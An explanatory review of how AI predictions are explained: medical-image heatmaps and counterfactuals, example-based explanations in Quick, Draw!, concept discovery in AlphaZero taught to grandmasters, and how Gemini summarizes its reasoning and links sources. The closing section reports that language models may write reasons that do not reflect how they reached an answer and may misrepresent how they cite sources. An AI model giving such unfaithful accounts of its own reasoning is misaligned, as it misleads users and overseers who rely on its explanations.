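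The practitioners agreed with at least 94.6% of the system's proposals not to refer a patient. This may reflect some over-reliance, but most patients don't need a referral, so practitioners who ignored the system would also have agreed with it most of the time. When the system proposed a referral, agreement ranged from 23.4% to 86.6%, depending on the practitioner. An ophthalmologist reviewed a sample of the referrals that the practitioners had rejected and judged that 93% were justified. Under-reliance was therefore a problem in this hospital, and circling the suspected lesions did not persuade every practitioner.

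### Comparing heatmaps with marked lesions

Retinal images are unusually well suited to checking heatmaps, because experts can mark every lesion that should affect the grade. Van Craenendonck and colleagues used 81 images from an Indian clinic, on which specialists had outlined haemorrhages, microaneurysms and two kinds of exudate (pale spots on the retina). They trained three networks to grade retinopathy and combined each with ten heatmap methods, including Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

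The researchers divided each image into a 10-by-10 grid of squares and found the 15 squares with the most lesion and the 15 with the highest heatmap values. The score is the share of the 15 squares that appear in both sets, so 6 shared squares give a score of 0.4. Squares chosen at random would score about 0.15. Microaneurysms are the first sign of the disease but made up 1% of the marked pixels, so the researchers gave each microaneurysm pixel 47 times the weight of a haemorrhage pixel.

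On the 54 images used for the main comparison, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.51. Every combination beat the random map, but the best, Grad-CAM on the VGG16 network, still missed about half of the squares. Its setting had been chosen on these same images, and it scored 0.48 on the remaining 27. In one image, its heatmap assigned no importance to a large haemorrhage.

The best method also depended on the type of lesion. Grad-CAM was best for haemorrhages and hard exudates, SmoothGrad for soft exudates, and guided backpropagation for microaneurysms. Guided backpropagation had failed the randomization tests, in which it behaved much like an edge detector. That behavior may explain why it did well on microaneurysms, which are small dark dots with sharp edges. A method could therefore find lesions without showing whether the model had used them.

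For the same reason, the score measures plausibility better than faithfulness. A low score can mean that the heatmap is wrong, or that it correctly shows a model that relies on other parts of the image. A single patch of abnormal new vessels is also enough for the highest grade, so a perfectly faithful heatmap might leave dozens of other lesions unmarked. Whatever the reason for a low score, a doctor who expects the heatmap to show where the disease is will be misled.

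Biswas and colleagues asked more directly whether models use the same criteria as doctors. They note that some earlier papers showed convincing heatmaps for severe disease but offered no evidence for mild or moderate disease, where a doctor is more likely to need help. They also point out that using different criteria isn't necessarily a fault, because such a model might complement a doctor.

Their automatic test is much more lenient than the grid. It takes the strongest 3% of pixels in an Integrated Gradients map, or the strongest 10% for Grad-CAM, and counts a match if at least one of them falls on a lesion. Pixels scattered at random over 3% of an image would hit a lesion of 100 pixels about 95% of the time. Many matches on this test would therefore be weak evidence that the model had found the lesions.

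### From where the model looked to what it saw

A heatmap that highlights a blood vessel doesn't show which of the vessel's properties the model used. Google researchers addressed this with StylEx, introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), which produces counterfactual images, altered versions of a picture that change the model's answer. For a picture classified as a cat, StylEx might enlarge the pupils and show that this lowers the probability of "cat" by 10 percentage points.

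StylEx needs a program that can redraw an image with one property changed. The researchers adapted StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic pictures. It controls each picture through a long list of numbers, and many of these numbers happen to govern a single visible property, such as the shape of an ear. An ordinary StyleGAN2 knows nothing about the classifier, however, and may leave out the tiny details on which a diagnosis depends. The researchers therefore trained it to minimize a sum of four penalties:

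Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

The adversarial penalty, L_adv, is high if a second network can distinguish the generated pictures from real ones. L_reg regularizes the generator. L_rec is high if the generator fails to reproduce the picture it was given. L_cls, the important addition, compares the classifier's output for the original with its output for the copy. If the classifier detects disease in the original but not in the copy, the generator has left out something that affects the classification and must learn to reproduce it.

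The software then searches for the properties that affect the classifier. For example, to find what would make 100 images classified as healthy look diseased, it raises and lowers each number in the list, redraws the images and records the change in the "diseased" score. The number with the largest average effect becomes the first attribute. If changing it raises the score strongly in 60 of the images, the software sets those aside and repeats the search on the other 40. A person then has to work out from the redrawn images what each attribute means.

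One test used a classifier for diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Changing at most ten attributes reversed the classification of every image. With an ordinary StyleGAN2, this reversed no classifications, because that generator produced only healthy retinas. For cats and dogs, changing ten attributes reversed only 25% of classifications, and reversing 94% took 40.

These figures have an advantage over heatmap scores because the researchers changed the image and observed the model's response, but they don't show that people understand the changes. In a separate study, participants recognized which of two animations showed the same attribute 92% to 98% of the time, but the animations were of faces, leaves, cats and dogs. Most people can recognize a larger pupil without the kind of training it takes to notice a slightly wider retinal vein.

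### Expert review of altered medical images

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, a Google study published in *eBioMedicine* in 2024, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) added a panel of experts to the procedure. They trained classifiers for eight tasks on retinal photographs, photographs of the front of the eye and chest X-rays. They then used StylEx to find the attributes that most affected each classifier. Machine-learning engineers, social scientists and medical specialists looked at the altered images and discussed what had changed and why it might help the classifier.

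Some attributes matched medical knowledge. Wider retinal veins raised the predicted probability that a person smoked, and narrower arteries raised the predicted probability of high blood pressure. The cataract classifier responded to the spoke-like opacities that doctors look for. These results suggest that StylEx can recover real signs, including ones that nobody had labelled.

The method also exposed probable spurious correlations. One classifier used photographs of the front of the eye to predict low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted likelihood of low haemoglobin. It also raised the predicted likelihood that the patient was female. Because low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a clue to age and sex.

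On chest X-rays, image exposure affected the prediction of disease. The panel suggested that hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients, and that these machines produce images of more variable quality. The paper describes the effect as underexposure in its summary but overexposure in its results, so the direction of the suspected problem is unclear.

Other attributes led to new hypotheses. Paler eyelid margins made the model more likely to predict poorly controlled blood sugar, which might reflect a disorder of the eyelid's oil glands that is more common in people with diabetes. A thicker pale ring around the cornea, a sign of age, made that prediction less likely. This surprised the panel, because blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel then noticed that the screening programme referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained may have been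 unusually healthy.

Both explanations are reasonable, but the panel formed them after seeing the results, and experts can often explain a pattern in either direction. The blood sugar classifier was also fairly weak. It scored 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and Lang and colleagues had aimed for about 0.8 or above. They present the explanations as hypotheses to test and state that their method can't establish causes.

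They also list cases in which the workflow fails. Sometimes the experts could see that an image had changed but couldn't describe how. Large changes could make the image unrealistic, and the generator needs a lot of data and computing power. It works best when the photographs have similar backgrounds and angles, so it would do worse on ordinary photographs of skin. The workflow is meant for people who study models and datasets, and as it stands, it may not reliably explain a particular prediction to a doctor.

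*TACE* (2024) also objects that StylEx often changes the shape of the organ when it alters a medical image. A counterfactual should change as little as possible. If the heart in an X-ray grows while the lungs also change shape, the viewer can't tell which change affected the classifier, and the result may not resemble any real patient. More recent work, such as *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, uses diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, to produce realistic retinal counterfactuals. More realistic images are easier for doctors to interpret, but researchers still have to check that only the intended features have changed.

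### What pathologists wanted to know

Heatmaps and counterfactual images are both based on the assumption that a doctor mainly wants to know why the model made a particular prediction. Google researchers examined this assumption in *Hello AI* (Cai and colleagues, 2019) by interviewing 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions for prostate cancer.

Besides the reasons behind single predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the assistant's general strengths and weaknesses, and what its designers had optimized it to do, before they used it. They also asked about its point of view, such as whether it graded borderline cases strictly or leniently. They compared this to what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade severely can allow for it.

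A developer can get much of this information without an explanation method, by testing the model on different groups of patients and recording where it does badly. For example, the retinopathy model that Kim and colleagues examined often graded mild cases as moderate. Doctors who knew this could have applied it to every borderline image, but a heatmap of one eye would not have revealed it.

In the interviews, pathologists said what they wanted, which may differ from what would improve their diagnoses. The doctors in Sayres and colleagues' study felt more confident with heatmaps but graded healthy eyes less accurately. Testing whether such an introduction reduces over-reliance would require a similar experiment in which only some doctors receive the information.

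## Similar drawings as explanations in Quick, Draw!

Most people lack the training that lets a doctor question a model's output. Google could study such users in large numbers through Quick, Draw!, an online game where players draw an object and a neural network tries to recognize it. *The effects of example-based explanations in a machine learning interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) used the game to test whether similar drawings could explain the network's mistakes.

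### Avocados, pears and potatoes

Suppose the game asks for an avocado and the network doesn't recognize the player's sketch. A normative example is a drawing of an avocado from the network's training data. Microsoft's *Image recognition*, which reproduces one of these explanations, describes it as examples of the drawings that taught the system what an avocado looks like. A comparative example comes from a class that the network thought the sketch resembled, such as pears or potatoes. Players saw one kind of example, both kinds or neither. As with the nearest neighbours that Google Cloud offered to businesses, people have to work out for themselves what the examples have in common.

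A player can learn different things from the two kinds of explanation. If most of the avocado drawings have a round stone in the middle and the player drew only the outline, they can guess what was missing and add it next time. A row of potato drawings suggests why the network went wrong, since a plain oval could also be a potato, but it doesn't show how to draw a better avocado.

In the experiment, 1,150 players rated how well they understood the system and how capable they thought it was. Cai and colleagues found that when the network failed to recognize a drawing, players who saw normative examples felt they understood it better and considered it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve players' opinions. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, add that explanations had no effect when the network had recognized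 the drawing.

Cai and colleagues suggest that comparative examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised players. Another possible reason, according to Delaney and colleagues, is that players could see drawings from as many as three contrasting classes. Comparing one sketch with a pear, a potato and a third object is harder than comparing it with several avocados.

Delaney and colleagues' own experiment suggests why the avocados might have seemed natural. They showed 42 people handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, such as a 5 classified as a 3, and asked them to edit each image to correct the error. Much explanation software looks for the smallest edit that would change the prediction, but people made larger edits that brought the image closer to a typical example of the correct digit. If people generally explain a failure by imagining a typical member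 of the right class, normative examples show them what they already have in mind. The researchers also tried this with Quick, Draw! sketches, but only in a pilot with five people.

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) observe that studies of other contrasting explanations have given inconsistent results. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, counterfactual explanations generally lowered participants' reported understanding, although six found them helpful and easy to read. Eleven participants described example-based explanations as easy to understand or a fast way to compare applications.

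### Was a higher opinion of the network a better one?

The network was equally capable whichever drawings a player saw, but normative examples raised players' opinion of it just after it had failed. That may have been fair if a single failure had made them underrate it, but otherwise the examples made them overrate it. The ratings alone don't show which happened. Conversely, a player who thinks less of the network after seeing potatoes that look nothing like the sketch has learned something true.

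Some evidence suggests that similar examples can make errors look more acceptable. In two experiments with 349 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found that people judged a digit classifier's mistakes to be more correct when they saw similar cases as explanations. Participants still noticed the errors, since they trusted the classifier less as its error rate rose above 4%. In Quick, Draw!, normative examples might similarly lead players to blame their own drawing if, for example, they drew an avocado without the stone that the other drawings show.

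### Feeling that one understands, and predicting

The players in Cai and colleagues' study rated their own understanding. In a stricter test, called forward simulation, people predict what a model will do with new inputs. For example, researchers could show players 20 new sketches of avocados and ask which ones the network would recognize. Players who had correctly learned that the network relies on the stone to identify an avocado should do better than those who merely found the examples reassuring.

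Similar examples may be especially likely to make users feel they understand a model without helping them predict what it will do. Participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for lay users, found similar examples intuitive. The examples didn't show how the AI reached its decision, so participants made up a decision process by comparing the items. One participant said that a similar example created trust "on an emotional level".

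Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured both how well people felt they understood an AI and how well they could predict its answers. Their 200 participants, about two-thirds of whom had no technical background, looked at wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line had 200 points. A peak in one stretch of 30 points put the line in class A, and a valley there put it in class B. Because the line had other peaks and valleys of similar size, participants needed a heatmap to find the right stretch. They practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each guess, then predicted its answers for another 20 without feedback, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

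For three of the four groups, the researchers made the heatmap less accurate by shifting it sideways. In the 70% group, it still covered about 21 of the 30 points that mattered.

| Share of the highlighted area in the right place | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
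| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

With the two least accurate heatmaps, participants did little better than guessing, yet 40% and 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed. Averaged over the four groups, participants' five ratings each had a correlation of at most 0.24 with their predictions. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct and mostly near zero otherwise. A product team relying on such ratings would therefore learn least about users' understanding when its explanations were wrong.

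Even a correct explanation often wasn't enough for participants to predict the answers or describe the pattern. Of the 51 participants with fully correct heatmaps, 28 predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 answers. Of the 23 who did better, 11 didn't describe the right pattern. They may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or perhaps they couldn't put it into words.

Baer and colleagues tested heatmaps on abstract curves and gave every group an explanation, so their results don't show how well similar drawings would work. A closer test is an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, which Delaney and colleagues describe. It used a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Users who saw examples or counterfactual explanations predicted test cases no more accurately than users who saw no explanation, and people followed the app's advice even when it was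 wrong. But in a study by Warren and colleagues, which Delaney and colleagues also describe, counterfactual explanations helped people predict the decisions of a simulated app that gave advice on drink-driving.

The feeling of understanding seems easier to produce. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people's average agreement that they understood an AI system was 3.12 without an explanation and 3.70 with one, where 3 is neutral. Visual, rule-based and verbal explanations had much the same effect. Either all three were equally informative or people respond partly to the mere presence of an explanation, and the ratings can't show which.

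Xuan (2024) warns that easily understood explanations can still mislead, because users are overconfident about information the explanations leave out. A row of avocado drawings, for example, doesn't show how close the player's sketch came to being recognized or whether adding a stone would have made a difference.

In its advice to designers, Microsoft claims that example-based explanations enable users to predict a system's behaviour, and lists the Quick, Draw! paper as a reference. Players' ratings of their own understanding are not evidence for that claim. Microsoft also warns that the way a system judges similarity may mean nothing to users, which would make its behaviour harder to predict from examples.

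### What Google advises designers to do

Google's *People + AI Guidebook* also lists the Quick, Draw! study as a reference. In the chapter on explanation and trust, Google PAIR writes that the best explanation is usually partial, covering what affects users' trust and decisions and omitting what is unknown, too complex or not useful. An explanation can describe the whole system, for example by listing leaf shape and colour among the features a plant app uses, or it can give the reason the app identified a particular plant as it did.

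One of PAIR's examples is a running app that recommends a route after 6 p.m. and warns that its recommendations don't include data on street lighting. PAIR prefers this to a general warning to be careful. The user learns what data is missing and can choose a well-lit road. This kind of partial explanation also addresses Xuan's concern, because it names the missing information. A plant app that mentions only leaf shape and colour may lead users to assume that it also takes into account everything else that matters.

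PAIR's advice on examples goes beyond what the Quick, Draw! results support. To help someone decide whether to trust the label "poison oak", it suggests showing the most similar images of poison oak (normative examples) and the most similar images of other leaves (comparative examples). If an app calls a plant harmless, the user needs to see a nearly identical picture of poison oak, even if it lowers their opinion of the app. A designer who wanted only high ratings might leave out the comparative examples. PAIR's suggestion is reasonable because it aims to prevent a dangerous mistake, though the experiment with players didn't test whether examples do this.

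PAIR also advises designers to explain an output when the system responds unexpectedly to something the user has just done. The Quick, Draw! study supports this at least for users' feelings, which the examples affected only after the network had failed. Explanations matter more when the stakes are high. A navigation app doesn't need to explain its arrival time for a daily commute, but it could tell someone driving to the airport that its traffic data refreshes only every hour.

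### When to show confidence

A model's confidence is often easier to show than its reasons, because most classifiers already compute it. PAIR describes four ways to present it: categories (such as high, medium and low), a list of the most likely answers, a percentage, or a graph. It recommends lists especially when confidence is low, because seeing several possible answers prompts users to rely on their own judgement. It considers percentages risky. Users may not know whether 80% is high for a particular task, and a music app may show a 97% match for a song the listener has played many times.

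The chapter suggests leaving confidence out if it doesn't affect what the user does. Few people would act differently at 85.8% than at 87%. Designers should also consider leaving it out if it could mislead, since a falsely high figure may cause users to accept a wrong answer.

Published research supports some of this advice. The title of a 2018 paper by Fernandes and colleagues, which PAIR cites, reports that certain graphs of uncertainty improved people's transit decisions. In Google's retinopathy study, a bar chart of the model's scores accounted for most of the doctors' improvement. However, the chart also showed the model's preferred grade, so the study can't separate the benefit of seeing the uncertainty from the benefit of seeing the prediction. Neither study establishes whether a plant app should show a percentage, so PAIR asks teams to test different displays on their own users and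 to show confidence only if it helps.

### When not to explain

PAIR sees no benefit in explaining a product that already works as people expect. A phone camera that described each adjustment to the light would only distract its user. Explanations had no effect in Quick, Draw! when the game recognized a drawing correctly, which modestly supports this advice. PAIR also advises against explanations that would reveal proprietary techniques or private data. Users may still want to know the reason in these cases, so PAIR tells designers to consider a partial explanation before deciding to give none.

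At the other extreme, it calls for complete disclosure when a government uses software to sentence criminals. The explanation should be detailed enough for an outsider to replicate the result, so that the decision can be fair and open to challenge. This recommendation is based on a principle of accountability rather than evidence that defendants would understand the explanation.

Much of the chapter's advice is hard to trace to particular evidence. PAIR says the guidebook also draws on dozens of Google user studies and design explorations, but their details are proprietary, so outsiders can't check how strongly they support the advice.

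PAIR suggests testing confidence displays by asking users how much they trust a recommendation, what else they want to know, what would increase their trust and how satisfied they are with the explanation. These questions also don't fully test PAIR's goal, which is for users to trust a product only when it deserves it. A high average rating could mean that they trust it too much. To test for this, the makers of a plant app could show users a mix of correct and incorrect identifications, with and without the explanation, and count how many of each they accept. The explanation helps if users reject more of the incorrect identifications without rejecting more of the correct ones.

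## Teaching chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

The best chess programs are stronger than any human player, so explaining their moves might teach experts something new. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a good program to study because it learned chess only by playing against itself. This also meant that it might have learned the game in a way that no human idea could describe. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) therefore began by looking in AlphaZero for ideas that chess players already use.

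### Familiar concepts in a self-taught network

AlphaZero has two parts. Given a position, a neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network repeatedly to explore lines of play before the program moves. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network.

The researchers defined each concept as a small function that gives a position a value, such as how freely one side's pieces can move. Some of these functions came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote 116 others. They computed each concept's value in up to 100,000 positions from human games, then trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations of one layer. The probe's weights form a concept activation vector, like those that TCAV uses. They tested each probe on new positions and repeated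 the process for every layer and for versions of the network saved during a million training steps.

A probe may succeed because the concept is easy to read off the board, so the researchers also trained probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights. For many concepts, both did poorly while probes on the trained network did well, so training had made the information easier to extract. Accuracy often stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluation from the difference in piece counts alone, the value of each piece approached the one beginners learn.

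Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. In his view, the version at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 because it valued the pieces more accurately, and the next version was mainly better at evaluating king safety. The probes and evaluations suggested that AlphaZero learned these concepts in much the same order.

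A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present in the network, but AlphaZero may not use it. One Stockfish concept, imbalance, could be predicted from early layers but not from the last shared layer, and it contributed almost nothing to AlphaZero's evaluation. For most concepts, the probes' accuracy levelled off or fell in the later layers, so human concepts leave much of what happens there unexplained.

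*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found a further limit in a different chess network. Probes detected "pawn play in the center" with 86% accuracy in ordinary chess but 75% in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Probes trained only on Chess960 reached 76%, so the network's version of the concept seems to depend partly on familiar positions.

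### Finding concepts that may be new

Several of the same researchers then looked for concepts that nobody had named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from the program's search. For a given position, the search produces the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several inferior lines. The researchers looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates them:

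v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ denotes the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ denotes those at the same point in an inferior line. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations of (3, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 1) in the inferior one. The direction (1, 0) gives 3 and 1, so it meets the condition. So does (1, 1), which gives 4 and 2, but the second neuron doesn't help separate the lines. The method minimizes the sum of the absolute weights, which favours directions that use few neurons. Reversing the inequality finds plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece.

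Schut and colleagues looked for knowledge that AlphaZero had acquired late in training by using positions where two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move. Many of the resulting directions fitted only one position or represented a familiar idea, so the researchers used two filters to remove them.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each direction, the researchers found other positions, called prototypes, where the same inequalities held. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

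For comparison, the researchers trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less. But the student trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions. The prototypes were therefore good general training material, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from any one concept.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected AlphaZero's activations for positions from grandmasters' games and from its own games. In one late layer, the activations varied in 7,857 independent directions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the main directions for AlphaZero's games than from the same number for the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

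The novelty score compares games, which are an incomplete record of what people know. A grandmaster might understand a plan from private analysis but rarely have a chance to play it. Schut and colleagues also accept that a new concept may combine ideas that are well known separately.

### Four grandmasters and three phases

The researchers then tested whether people could learn the concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, and gave each a different set of three or four concepts. In Phase 1, the players chose moves in four positions per concept. In Phase 2, they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In Phase 3, they chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. The researchers divided the positions between Phases 1 and 3 at random and never told the players which ones shared a concept.

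The players had a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's solution. In each phase, the players summarized their thinking in their own words.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

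The published paper gives the last change as 6%, which doesn't match its counts. Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

One Phase 1 puzzle shows what the grandmasters were trying to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square from which it helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreats to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in Phase 1 and two of four in Phase 3.

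The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new". One described a plan as useful but "not natural", and the positions were also described as "very complicated". These comments are some evidence that the concepts were unfamiliar, since grandmasters are best placed to judge. But a player can admire a move without being able to find a similar one, so the Phase 3 scores are better evidence of learning.

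### Learning, luck or practice

If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. However, the numbers of concepts on which scores rose, fell and stayed level imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the gain less than three times its standard error. This calculation also treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent, although they came from only four players. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions require a larger one.

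Practice is harder to rule out because the study had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The players may have got used to the task, or the second set may have been easier. With only four puzzles per concept in each phase, a random division can easily make one set easier than the other.

Phase 2 also showed the players what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Grandmaster 1 had missed all 12 puzzles and could have concluded that the natural move was usually wrong. Looking for unusual moves in Phase 3 might then have raised the score without any understanding of the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level routinely search for non-obvious ideas, so such a hint should affect them less than it would weaker players. That is reasonable, but these players missed three-quarters of the puzzles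 in Phase 1, so a hint could still have helped them.

When the researchers taught the student network, they controlled for general learning by training it on random positions. They could have done something similar with the grandmasters by including some puzzles from another player's set in Phase 3, since each player had a different set of concepts. If players had improved just as much on those puzzles, the gain would probably have come from practice or from looking for unusual moves.

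The grandmasters also received no explanation in words. Schut and colleagues wanted to avoid the errors a generated description might contain, and they argue that any description would make a new concept sound like an old one. Chess players are also used to learning from sets of puzzles on a theme. But as with the drawings in Quick, Draw!, the players had to work out what the examples had in common.

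The researchers found this difficult too. They describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and defensive purposes, but that could describe much of good chess. They concede that it is perhaps not immediately clear what the concept's positions have in common. A player who improved may therefore have learned something useful that differs from what the vector represents. That difference would matter to a researcher who wanted to know what AlphaZero had learned, though not to someone who only wanted to play better.

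Outsiders can repeat part of the experiment because the researchers published all the puzzles. They did not release AlphaZero's code or the players' individual answers.

### What chess provides that other fields lack

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues write in the 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that chess has "an ultimately verifiable 'truth' in the position". Researchers can analyse almost any position with a program far stronger than any human player, so they can mark even a world champion's answer wrong. The marking was still imperfect, because AlphaZero provided both the lessons and the answers used for marking. In a position with several good moves, a sound answer that differed from AlphaZero's would have counted as a mistake.

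In Google's retinopathy study, specialists set the correct grades. If a model detected a sign of disease that no specialist knew, grades based on that sign would look like errors. Researchers might have to follow patients for years to find out whether the model was right. They would also lack an equivalent of the huge archive of human games that Schut and colleagues used to estimate what people already knew.

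*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) notes that the discoveries of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, have not yet led to new human intuitions. It argues that people adopt a machine's strategy only if they can recognize that it is better, learn it and pass it on. Players of the board game Go seem to have adopted machine strategies without any method for extracting concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues as evidence that human players improved by adopting ideas from superhuman programs.

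*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a test much like Phase 3 for scientific discoveries. The strongest evidence that a machine has communicated a discovery would be that scientists taught by it can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before. Predictions and experiments would provide the independent check that programs provide in chess, though usually much more slowly.

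The grandmasters' results may not apply to ordinary players either. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the lines chess programs recommend are often too hard for most people to follow, especially non-experts. A club player who copied AlphaZero's queen sacrifice could easily make a mistake on the next move and lose. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) proposes choosing advice based on how the person is likely to continue, instead of assuming perfect play. The approach did well in simulations, and the researchers designed an experiment with 20 club players to test it.

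Two recent studies use designs that could separate the effects of teaching from those of practice. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) taught people two basic chess tactics with useful explanations, empty explanations or none. Everyone got the same puzzles in the same order. If people given empty explanations improve as much as those given useful ones, the content of the explanations can't be the reason for the improvement.

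*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) gave each participant 30 puzzles: ten without advice, ten with advice from a person and ten with advice from a language model. It rotated the puzzles between conditions across groups, so that easier puzzles would not favour one kind of advice. Both studies taught ideas that people already knew. Using the same designs with AlphaZero's concepts would show whether the concepts themselves improve people's play and whether describing them in words adds anything to the examples.

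## How Gemini's answers are explained to users

Unlike AlphaZero, which could only show the grandmasters its moves, Gemini, Google's family of large language models, can also describe in words how it reached an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing the probabilities of the next token from all the text so far. Depending on the product, users can see a summary of the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, links to web pages, or both.

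### Summaries of the model's reasoning

The Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models write a passage of reasoning, which Google calls thinking, before they answer. The model computes its answer partly from this passage, which improves results on complex tasks such as mathematics and coding. In its developer guide, Google calls the passage the model's "raw thoughts" and doesn't release it. Developers can turn on an option to receive a condensed version, called a thought summary, and show it to their own users.

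Developers pay for every token of the raw thoughts, even though they receive only the summary. Google also returns an encrypted record of the thoughts, which a developer's software can send back in the next turn of a conversation but can't read. Sometimes there is no summary, and Google advises developers to allow for this in its Japanese guide, *Gemini の思考*, since some kinds of thought, such as images, may have no summary in words.

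A thought summary can be unfaithful because it omits an important step, or because the raw thoughts were already a poor account of how the model reached the answer. Developers can't check for omissions without the raw thoughts. Google still recommends the summaries for debugging and tells developers that they can see how Gemini "arrived at its conclusion", although a summary can't guarantee this.

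### How search answers get their links

AI Overviews are the generated answers that appear above Google's ordinary search results. AI Mode is a related feature for longer, more complicated questions. Google tells website owners that both features retrieve web pages with its core ranking systems and then write an answer from those pages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model also generates related searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the extra searches might cover the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing them.

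Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, gave a similar outline on a podcast, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares Insight On Black Box AI Models In Search*. The older retrieval and ranking systems find the results, and AI Overviews combine and summarize text, snippets and titles from some of them. Neither account explains how the software chooses among the pages it has found.

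Google's *AI features and your website* says that the models identify more supporting pages while they are generating the response. Some linked pages may therefore agree with a sentence without having contributed to it.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that 29.8% of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. They infer that Google selects sources for overviews by a different mechanism from its search ranking. Query fan-out could explain at least some of the difference, since a page about herbicides may rank high for one of the extra searches and low for the original question.

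Google makes a weaker claim for the links in the Gemini app. Its help page *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes them as sources and related content, says they may relate to only parts of the response, and notes that some responses have none. An older version of the page, *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, described a feature that used Google Search to find pages similar to a statement in the answer. It warned that the linked page was not necessarily what Gemini had used. The current version doesn't mention the feature.

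Asking Gemini where it got a statement is not a reliable way to find the source. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that the model can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

### Why written reasoning may not be the cause of an answer

A model may take its final answer from its written reasoning, or it may lean towards an answer on reading the question and then write reasons to fit. The text can look the same in both cases. Training doesn't necessarily prevent the model from fitting reasons to an answer, because a common method rewards correct final answers without checking whether the steps are correct or complete.

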